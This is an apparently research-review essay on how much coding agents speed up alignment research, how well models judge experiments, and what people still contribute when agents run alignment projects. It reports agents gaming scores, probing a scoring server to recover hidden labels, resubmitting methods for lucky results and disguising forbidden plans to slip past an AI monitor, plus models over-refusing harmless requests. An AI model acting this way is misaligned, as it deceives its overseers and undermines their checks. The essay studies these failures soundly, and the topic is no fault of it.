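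Kwa also uses the eightfold figure to estimate a minimum for the elasticity. If the elasticity were zero, code and other work would have to grow in step. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only double the other work by spending the whole day on it, so useful code could at most double. An elasticity of 0.3 would allow an eightfold rise, but only if coding sped up by a factor of about 114 and fell to 3.5% of working time, which Kwa finds implausibly low. Kwa concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5, and so that strong complementarity is unlikely.

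That lower bound is less certain than the uplift estimate because it rests on Kwa's belief that Anthropic's contributors still spend more than 17% of their time coding. It isn't clear what counts as coding for someone who directs agents and hasn't typed a line of code in months. The 17% figure is easy to believe if coding includes writing instructions and reading the results, but the true figure could be near zero if only typing counts.

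The uplift estimate also depends on *s*, the share of the day a person used to spend coding. Kwa fixes it at one half, roughly the median of what people said when asked, and acknowledges that a fuller analysis should vary it. At an elasticity of 1 and eightfold output, someone who used to code for 30% of the day gets an uplift of 1.87, and someone who coded for 70% gets 4.29. The share of time spent coding varies at least that much among alignment researchers.

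### Objections to counting lines

All of this assumes that a line of code is worth the same in 2026 as in 2024. Kwa relaxes this assumption in a second version of the model, where AI speeds up high-stakes code much less than throwaway code. If half of all coding time used to go to low-stakes code, an eightfold total implies a speed-up of about 23 times on that half and only 2.8 times on the rest. Uplift falls to 2.49, or to between 2.33 and 2.66 across the splits Kwa considers plausible.

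AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers worked both with and without AI, and they added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central value, which reduces the eightfold rise to 4.4 and uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. One counterargument is that verbosity can't explain the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code when that growth began and newer models don't seem much wordier. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa concedes that code could still bloat if people stop reading it.

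A harder objection to answer is that much of the new code may be barely useful. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) compare how much faster a person could now do the old work with how much longer the new work would have taken without AI. They prove that the true gain in value lies between these two measures if doubling every task doubles the total value of the work.

Suppose coding takes up half of a 40-hour week, AI makes it 8 times faster, and the elasticity is 1. The old week's work now takes 22.5 hours, a gain of 1.78 times. The new week's work would have taken 180 hours by hand, a gain of 4.5 times. The value of the work rises 2.83 times. A person asked how much AI helps could truthfully answer 1.78 or 4.5, which is one reason METR (2026) asked about speed and value separately in a survey of people's work with AI tools.

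The upper measure can overstate the benefit by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill use the name "Cadillac tasks" for work that people never did when it took a long time but now do in quantity because it is quick. One of them started building personal apps with Claude Code once a model could produce a working app on the first attempt. Each app would previously have taken months, so the time saved looks enormous, but he hadn't been making apps before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him.

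Kwa's examples from METR are a diagram of every dependency between a project's tasks, a web page for watching long agent runs, and a redo of a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. Part of the reply is that the model already allows for diminishing returns to code. The other part sets a lower bound on the value of the coding these tools would have taken by hand. If someone chooses to spend an hour with an agent on such a tool, that hour must be worth about as much as an hour of ordinary work. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on these tools, so an hour with an agent replaces fewer than 25 hours of hand-coding, and each of those hours is worth at least 4% of an ordinary hour.

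The bound, like the rest of the inference, holds only if people spend their time well. Kwa attributes part of the METR developers' misjudgment of their own speed to inexperience, which Anthropic's staff don't share, but accepts that coding with agents is often more fun than coding used to be and that people may do too much of it. Someone already convinced that code and judgment are strong complements could therefore reverse Kwa's argument and take an eightfold rise in code as evidence of wasted code. Kwa's model alone can't rule that out.

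The average also depends on whose output Anthropic counts, and it counts anyone who authored code in the past twelve months as an active contributor. If salespeople have begun to code, they probably pull the average down. If occasional contributors have stopped coding, the average has risen without anyone becoming more productive, though Kwa doubts this happened on a large scale. A larger problem for alignment is that product teams may account for much of the growth.

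Nate Rush, one of those at METR who disagreed with parts of the note, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa drew too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise in code output is nearer 2.5-fold. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of about 1.6. After considering all the objections, Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. The uplift would be higher if AI also helps with other work. A 1.3-fold speed-up there would raise the simplest model's estimate from 2.83 to 3.22. These numbers don't measure the pace of progress, which also depends on research compute.

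### Evidence from finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the elasticity by following code through to the finished product. They combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on more than 100,000 developers, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases of finished software by 20%.

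A rise of 741% is an 8.4-fold increase, almost exactly the figure that Kwa started from. Kwa's simplest formula would give an uplift of 2.9 for that increase, but releases rose by a factor of only 1.2. The pattern across the stages fits an elasticity of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, well below Kwa's bound. Demirer and colleagues also found that new apps had become more common on four large app marketplaces, but total use of newly launched apps had not grown.

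This doesn't refute Kwa. A release may contain more than it used to, and the researchers could judge software quality only indirectly. Their elasticity also describes code that is reviewed, merged and shipped, which throwaway research scripts are not. And it isn't low enough to reduce Kwa's uplift by itself. With an elasticity of 0.25 and an eightfold rise in code, Kwa's formulas still give an uplift of about 2.5, but only if coding has become about 270 times faster and takes 1.5% of people's time, which is true of hardly anyone on GitHub. It is more plausible that much of the extra code does little for the final product.

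Reports from inside Anthropic support this. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that interactive agents worked six times as many hours as employees in August. Human attention has become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, so employees have started monitoring agents and building tools that show what the agents are doing.

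Code and the rest of research are probably complements, and the second premise is right about the direction. But the scarce input in these studies is human attention in general, some of which goes to choosing and interpreting experiments and some to engineering work, namely reviewing code and building monitoring tools.

### Differences between people

Someone deciding whether to become a better engineer or a better judge of experiments needs to know how much an advantage in either skill is worth once everyone has an agent. Averages don't show who gains, and Kwa's note doesn't cover this question, so the arithmetic below extends the model with invented inputs.

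If the elasticity is 1 and two people differ only in that one gets twice as much done in each hour of judgment, they produce 1 and 1.41 units of research before AI. A coding speed-up of 8 raises their output to 2.83 and 4.0. The better judge is still 41% ahead, but the absolute gap has grown from 0.41 to 1.17 units. An employer who pays for output and could once ignore the difference might now pay a good deal for it.

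The same is true of engineering if agents multiply whatever skill a person brings. An engineer who was twice as fast by hand, and gets the same eightfold speed-up, also goes from 1.41 to 4.0. If agents instead bring everyone to the same speed, the fast and slow engineers both reach 2.83, and the old advantage disappears. Agents could also give one of two equally fast engineers an advantage, if that engineer is better at dividing up a job and noticing when the agent has gone wrong. With a speed-up of 12 where others get 8, that engineer would reach 3.46 against 2.83, a lead of 22%. Matching the person with doubled judgment would take a speed-up of 16.

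The elasticity changes these leads. The table gives the output of a person with one skill doubled, divided by that of an average colleague, on the assumption that agents multiply engineering skill:

| Elasticity *e* | Either skill doubled, before AI | Judgment doubled, with agents | Engineering doubled, with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.63 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.11 | 1.89 |

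If agents level engineering skill instead, every entry in the last column becomes 1.00. Engineering skill can therefore lose value in two ways. Complementarity shrinks a good engineer's lead, and levelling removes it entirely, whatever the elasticity.

The best available evidence on whether coding agents level differences in skill comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A session counted as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. This gap held steady over seven months. Knowledge of the task made a bigger difference. Novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate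 or better in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%.

AI seems to level differences in the ability to write code and amplify the advantage of understanding the problem. This fits the case for judgment fairly well, but the study has two limits. First, it includes people doing different jobs, such as an accountant automating a reconciliation and an engineer repairing a training framework, so similar success rates don't mean that either could do the other's work. Second, it measures expertise in the specific task, which Claude rated from how precisely people framed their instructions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. By that standard, a person who knows how a training run is split across chips is an expert when the run goes wrong, and most people would call that person an engineer. People with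 intermediate expertise also got much of the benefit, which suggests that a working grasp of a system is enough to get most of the gain on ordinary tasks.

Demirer and colleagues found larger gains among less active developers, which might be another sign of levelling, though developers can be less active on GitHub for many reasons other than lack of skill.

Better evidence wouldn't be hard to collect. Kwa suggests comparing how Anthropic's staff divided their time before and after agents arrived. The elasticity is near 1 if coding still takes about the same share of their time, and lower if that share has collapsed. The survey would need a separate category for directing and checking agents, or the result would depend on how people classified most of their day.

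To test for levelling, a laboratory could give engineers of known ability the same specified experiment, with and without the same agent, and have the results scored by someone who doesn't know who produced them. At least one of the jobs should contain a fault like Hugging Face's shared random seed, because agents are most likely to hide differences between engineers when the specification is clean and nothing breaks. The laboratory could then vary who designs the experiment. If good designs beat mediocre ones by a wider margin when agents build the experiments than when people do, agents have made judgment more valuable.

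## How well AI systems choose and interpret experiments

Good judgment becomes more valuable when code is easy to produce, but people benefit from that only while AI systems can't supply the judgment as well. Those who expect this limitation to last usually argue that nobody knows how to train a model to have good judgment.

Companies can train models to write code because a computer can check the result. The model attempts a task thousands of times, automatic tests pass or fail each attempt, and training reinforces whatever led to a pass. There is no comparable test for whether a research question was a good choice. The lie-detector team might need years to find out whether lies told on request were a good way to study strategic deception, and it would never find out what the projects it turned down would have shown. Someone who finishes three projects a year has only three outcomes to learn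 from, and colleagues may dispute how to judge all of them. The personal blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* sets out this argument before doubting it: on questions like what to research, the internet offers neither plentiful training data nor a reliable signal to reward. Choices in safety research are especially hard to check. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) note in *TASTE* that work on misalignment often involves forecasting the risks of future AI systems, and nobody can check those forecasts yet.

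Anthropic replies that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Nobody could write a test suite for explaining jokes either. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods may not produce the ability to choose problems, but adds that ideas which change the whole field arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again. This is a fair description of how companies make models more capable, but alignment researchers can less often measure whether their latest attempt was better.

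The argument from checking also applies to fewer cases than people use it for. Once the lie-detector team has matched its topics, it can test a choice of layer in minutes. If training needs fast feedback, models should be good at choosing experiments when a trustworthy score exists and poor at choosing between projects. The results of tests published in 2026 mostly fit that pattern.

### Experiments aimed at a known score

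In the TasteVal benchmark, one model designs experiments and a fixed coding agent runs them. It covers the decisions with the fastest feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks, including curating training data and hardening a model against adversarial prompts, and allowed 40 hours on a single H100 chip per attempt. They recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant areas, paid them to read up on the field beforehand, and gave them the same coding agent and budget. At least two people attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

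The main measure is a ratio of computing time:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs to reach a score / chip hours the model needs to reach the same score

If the model passes the best expert's final score after 20 hours and the expert took 40, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results differ enormously from task to task. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary.

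The model's figure averages six attempts per task while the human figure takes the best of two or more, which puts the model at a disadvantage. But the comparison also favors the model, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, and few researchers now work without that help. Opus 5.5 also refused one of the eight tasks, though leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result.

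Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled every 14.6 months. Models have mostly become faster at matching a good expert's results, and have improved on those results more slowly.

Alignment researchers rarely have a score as clear as TasteVal's, so a smaller follow-up is more relevant to them. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn told the models that a hidden score existed but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had known how the score worked. If Opus 5.5's multiplier fell by the same proportion, it would still be about 1.1, roughly level with those experts.

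Both models in the follow-up sensibly built their own test sets. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. The older Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and its scores on that data often predicted its scores on the hidden data poorly. The lie-detector team made the same mistake when it held back 400 of its own answers, including those about cars and rivers.

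Models are also getting better at predicting the results of experiments without running them. Jaffe and Sherburn had several models forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main trial. Repeating the previous score as the forecast gives an error of 0.61, and random variation between runs keeps the error from falling below about 0.21. Models have closed half of that gap, and on the current trend would close 90% of it by October 2030. Forecasts that accurate would let a laboratory skip many experiments, but for now models gain far more from running experiments than from predicting their results.

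### Reading results and deciding what to do next

Jaffe and Sherburn read the transcripts and found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the strongest human runs, people first measured how much the score varied across repeats of the same training, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people typically changed one thing at a time.

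A model can chase a lucky gain and still score well, because when the score is the goal, the mistake only wastes a few hours of computing. In alignment work, the main result is usually the conclusion itself. If the lie-detector team announced that one probe beat another by two points on 400 answers, a gap that chance often produces, it would have no other result to report when the gap disappeared.

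The research group Epoch AI found a related weakness when it gave six models tasks from its own work. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability. The standard is one organisation's own and covers much besides research, including graphic design, but it is closer to ordinary research work than a task with a scoring script is.

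Anthropic has tested how well Claude models choose the next step in an investigation. It reviewed real Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour that sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic gave various Claude models the work up to that moment and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the suggestion from Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, 64% of the time.

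These figures are easy to misread, because the researcher had made a poor choice in every one of the 129 cases. At 51%, Opus 4.5 was about level with known mistakes. A footnote describes a control set of 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours. If the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the judge would prefer the model in this share of all decisions:

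0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

This exceeds one half only when *d* is above 0.68. A researcher who gets more than a third of such decisions right would therefore do worse by always deferring to the model. The suggestions could still be valuable as second opinions, except that a researcher mid-session doesn't know which kind of moment it is.

The test also relies on Claude to judge Claude. Hong found that models rated their own output above better human work, which would inflate the 64%. The control set is some reassurance, since a judge that always favoured models would have favoured them there too. Another limitation, in both sets, is that the judge was given the outcome of the researcher's choice but had to predict the outcome of the model's. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number, because both models were tested on the same moments.

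### Having ideas and ranking them

Models now produce many reasonable experiments. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven language-processing papers that had appeared weeks earlier. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of copies, and proposed five small experiments each time. Before anything ran, the model set a threshold for each result, estimated the probability that the result would pass, and ranked the five experiments. Separate coding agents then attempted every experiment, including those ranked last, because research like this usually lacks evidence of what the rejected experiments would have shown.

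Three AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Most of the rest repeated earlier work or were of little value. AI reviewers judged that 73 of the 194 went beyond the original paper and were not obvious. Overall, two thirds of the experiments extended the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims and only 5% opened a new direction. At Epoch, Hong similarly saw models reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

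People may not be more original than AI models under the same conditions. A model classified 540 of TasteVal's model-written submissions, about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, and the experts' submissions. It found no component in any of them that was new to the literature. Both the experts and the models mostly combined known techniques, and 40 hours on one chip may not leave time for much else.

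The models in Kanke's study were worse at choosing among their ideas than at generating them. Their first choice was the experiment that the auditors valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment they had written down first did about as well, and it was the same as their first choice in 47% of cases. The models tended to write the obvious ideas first and then rank the list in roughly that order. The experiments they ranked first were also more likely to pass their thresholds than those they ranked last. Choosing this way is reasonable for avoiding failure but poorly suited to finding surprising results.

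Their forecasts were better. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so a perfect score is zero. The models averaged 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the typical pass rate. But a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five short proposals forecast just as well, so the searching and reading the designer did to develop the experiments gave it no measurable advantage in predicting their results.

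Whether a result passed its threshold is also a poor summary of it. In four cases, models tested whether a system's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at five percentage points and passed, while the fourth set it at eight and failed. All three reviewers still read the four results as evidence for the same conclusion.

Kanke's study has no human baseline, and models supplied every label. These limitations matter most for the ranking result. The auditors knew how the experiments had turned out, two of the three were among the models under test, and they too tended to rank obvious experiments highly. A proposer with better judgment than the auditors might therefore have received a lower score.

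### Choosing which project matters

Choosing which experiments to run is the decision the field most wants to make well, and the hardest to check. *TASTE* is the most direct test of it. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research. One proposed measuring whether a model can attack a monitoring system more successfully if it notices side effects of being monitored, such as delays. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, then revised their scores after discussing disagreements in pairs.

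Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person picked the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

Even the 60% score could be due to chance. Random guessing on 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 5.2 percentage points. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Every model except Fable 5 scored within two standard deviations of chance.

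But Fable 5 was probably doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, its choices matched the researchers' 69% of the time, which is unlikely by chance. Its overall score implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right. Both proposals in each of those pairs answered the same question, and the models gave that question too much weight even though their instructions said not to focus on how well the proposals answered it. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from models following the prompt too closely, which developers can probably correct more easily than poor judgment.

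Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong, a discussion forum, objected that people could discuss and revise their scores while the models could not. One reader doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The timetable supports that doubt, since researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion.

Other tests of this ability use what happened to a project after publication. Mahajan, Yilin and yix, in *TastyBench* (2025), ranked 38 papers on training language models by how quickly they gathered citations. They fitted a straight line to each paper's citations over time:

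citations(t) = a + b × t

The test ranked 38 papers by how fast they gained citations. Models compared two papers at a time from short descriptions that left out the results, and picked either the project they would pursue or the one that would gain citations faster. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all predicted poorly, however the question was worded. Those models are a year old, and the test has no human baseline. Citations may also depend more on famous authors and large computing budgets than on good ideas. All 38 papers were successful enough to have at least 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model would recognise a bad project.

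AI systems are known to be poor at recognising bad projects. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 1,099 proposals from papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers had rated how sound the methods were. According to Kanke, models that judge such proposals are strongly biased towards approval, which makes them little help when there are too many ideas to pursue.

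Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found in November that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. One scholar's work in one field is a narrow basis for comparison, but the result is still useful evidence because the same models did both tasks in a single test, so differences between benchmarks can't explain the gap.

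### Why the results diverge

In TasteVal, a model was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, but in *TASTE*, a model of the same generation could only guess between two safety proposals. The difference must come from the tasks. In TasteVal, a model can be wrong repeatedly and recover because it learns from each experiment before designing the next, whereas in *TASTE* it reads two proposals and answers once. TasteVal therefore rewards efficient search, and its results don't imply that a model could have predicted which approach would win.

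The standards differ as well. Jaffe and Sherburn compare scores that the submissions really achieved, while Baig and colleagues compare opinions. Opinions can be wrong, and a little algebra gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose each researcher picks the truly better proposal with probability *q*, and that their mistakes are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

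agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement of 77% gives *q* = 0.87. A perfect judge of projects would then match the researchers' choices only 87% of the time, and a model that matches them 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time. So noise in the labels makes the best model look slightly worse than it is, but explains little of the gap between the model and people.

The assumption of independence may be wrong, though, because safety researchers read the same papers and attend the same programmes. If they share a mistaken view of what works, they will agree with one another, and a model that disagrees with them may be right. Kanke recounts an earlier series of studies in which expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. The models' advantage disappeared when other researchers carried the ideas out. That result went against the models,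 but it shows that judgments of an idea on paper can be far from how it turns out.

No test yet combines the two strengths by having models choose between two safety projects and then carrying out both. Such a test would be expensive and might be inconclusive. After the lie-detector project ended, its members could still disagree about whether it had made future systems safer.

### Which kinds of judgment are still scarce

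Judgment about experimental design no longer resists automation when a good score exists. Africa expected no substantial automation of research taste for 18 months, and TasteVal appeared only seven months into that period. The forecast has held up so far for choosing what the field should work on. *TASTE* shows no clear improvement with newer models, though its 92 pairs are too few to detect a modest one.

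Whether a laboratory needs good judgment also depends on what an experiment costs. In Kanke's study, proposing, building and running an experiment cost between three and five dollars on average. At that price, it is easier to run five ideas than to rank them well. The human proposals that Baig and colleagues started from called for four months of work by one or two people, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Running five of those to see which was worth doing would be too expensive, so a laboratory has to judge them beforehand.

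Three decisions therefore still depend heavily on people: which expensive project to start, whether a measurement captures what the team cares about, and how much a result proves. The evidence on choosing projects comes from *TASTE* and from Hall and Myers. The conclusion about interpreting results rests on TasteVal's transcripts and the trial at Epoch. It is less secure, because developers could easily train models to repeat experiments with new seeds. The evidence on measurement is the thinnest. Hiding the score roughly halved the models' efficiency, but in every test a person had still decided what the score should be.

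People find these decisions hard too. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed with one another 53% of the time, which is close to chance. They disagreed most often about how well a technique would work, how future systems would behave, and how to weigh importance against tractability and novelty. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. Agreement rose clearly above chance only when a researcher had both discussed a proposal and felt strongly confident about it. Asking for a quick opinion about a written proposal therefore appears to be a poor way for a laboratory to identify people with better judgment than their colleagues.

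## What people still contribute when agents run alignment projects

A benchmark that tests a single decision can't show how much work is left for people over a whole project. In 2026, several teams gave agents the implementation and much of the experimental reasoning on real research problems, and described what the human members had done themselves.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers imitate that situation by training a strong language model on labels from a weaker one, which makes many mistakes. They hope the stronger model ends up much better than the weaker one. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described giving this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6.

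In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The teacher's own accuracy is the floor, and the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels is the ceiling. The score is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and recovered 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling. The agents recovered 97% in five days (800 cumulative hours), for about $18,000 in computing and model use. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

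The comparison favours the agents because they could invent methods while the people tuned old ones, and because the two people worked only 140 hours between them over a week. The agents could also submit as many solutions for scoring as they liked, so some of the 97% may come from picking lucky runs. But the gain was not all luck, because the best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, which the agents had not used to develop it, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

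The researchers then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes it as the agents' most effective method, but the paper identifies it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap. Wen and colleagues traced the failure to how they had extracted the larger model's preferences, which gave too weak a signal to correct the labels. They had tried only one simple way to extract them, so the trial is weak evidence about whether such methods can work at full scale.

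The agents also gamed the score. On the mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct and had the student choose it and ignore the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. The researchers had mixed programs from several models so that writing style wouldn't give away the answer, but an agent worked out which programs came from the same model and how often that model's programs worked.

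In the most elaborate trick, agents used the scoring server to recover the correct labels, all of which the researchers had removed from the agents' workspaces. An agent could submit its predictions, change one, submit again and learn the right answer from whether the score rose. With 1,000 test questions and a 20-point gap, a single answer moves the score by 0.005. Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours.

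None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they detected them and disqualified the entries. They also kept the mathematics and coding problems out of the main search because the agents could solve both without the teacher.

### Ten failures that people already knew how to measure

In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced a few kinds of misbehaviour in models with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, extended the approach to ten kinds, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They gave each failure to a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed ways of retraining small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

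The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each benchmark, they measured how much a method closed the gap to a perfect score, then combined the results with a geometric mean. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third has an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents couldn't score well if they neglected one benchmark.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for a far stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The data brought the Opus model's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

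To compare the agents with humans, Chen's team recruited 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had published on at least one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to write a training method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and trained the model with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, and the participants were paid $150.

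The people never saw any results, so they couldn't fix their ideas. A first attempt that made one benchmark slightly worse scored zero, and on three of the seven failures no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts. Even if those attempts were all equally good and differed only by random noise, the best would score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the human and agent scores as directly comparable. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both trained the model to answer under pressure as it would when asked plainly. Much of the agents' lead probably came from being able to try again.

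In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let 30 others choose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. In the April study, giving each agent a different, vague starting point had helped a lot, but when Chen's team gave five agents five different human ideas, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. These results suggest that a person's advice about which method to try first adds little once a project has a good score and existing literature. The agents still had human ideas to draw on, because every run began with a review of papers mostly written by people.

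"Well-characterized" in the title means that people already have a measure of the failure. That excludes failures that nobody has seen yet, that are too rare to measure, or that appear only when a model works for days. It also excludes problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. The version on Anthropic's blog has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

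### What a worse score would have produced

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when people design the measurement badly. They had one team of agents work on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The winning method closed 71% of the distance on that benchmark, but closed only 2% on a second and widened it by 12% on a third. The agents had improved the benchmark score without fixing the underlying failure, much as the lie-detector probe had learned to recognise cars.

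A model could also score well on a single benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. Some methods that scored very well produced models that answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. The researchers caught these failures only because they had added a separate check for excessive refusal.

Even the finished measurements had a weakness. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow instructions fell in all ten main results, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and each drop passed because it could have been noise. If the methods had no effect and the ten tests were independent, all ten results would fall only once in 1,024 times. The tests used the same 200 prompts, so they weren't fully independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.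 According to the paper, the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged. An automatic pass or fail on each method would have hidden the consistent decline.

In this study, AI monitors did much of the checking for cheating. One read each method's code before training, and another searched the agents' records afterwards. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result.

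### A research question with no score to raise

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them a score to work toward. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original researchers to grade the results as if reviewing for a conference. One question, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other, about detecting when data in tables has changed, was not an alignment question. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus chips for experiments.

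The agents did all the research engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of chip hours without trouble. People had to fix one bug in the agent software. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents began with hypotheses close to those of the original researchers, but dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. The persona agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, and finished with nearly two thirds of its model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the objections the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when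 they should have changed their experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults, though stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant gaming of the kind Wen's and Chen's teams saw. Their agents had no score to raise. They were honest, dropping their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them and providing code to reproduce every result, but they gave up too early.

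Open-ended work is hard to score automatically. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) examines agents that try to explain which parts of a language model perform a given computation. The agents' explanations can vary a lot from run to run, and there is often no established correct answer to compare them with.

### Sorting the human work

The table sorts what people did in the three alignment projects.

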